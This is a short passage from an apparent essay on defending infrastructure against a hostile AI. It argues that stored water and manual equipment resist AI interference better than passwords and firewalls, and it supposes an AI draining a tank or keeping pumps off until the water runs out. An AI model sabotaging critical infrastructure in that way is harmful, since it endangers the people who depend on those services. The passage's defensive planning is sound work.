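This doubt applies less to stored supplies and manual equipment than to passwords and firewalls. A tank holding ten days of water lasts about ten days whether an AI, a faulty update or a storm stopped the pumps. An AI could drain the tank beforehand if it controlled the outlet, or keep the pumps off until the water ran out, so these measures mainly give crews more time. The extra days would be most useful if crews could get the pumps running without any computer that the AI could reach.
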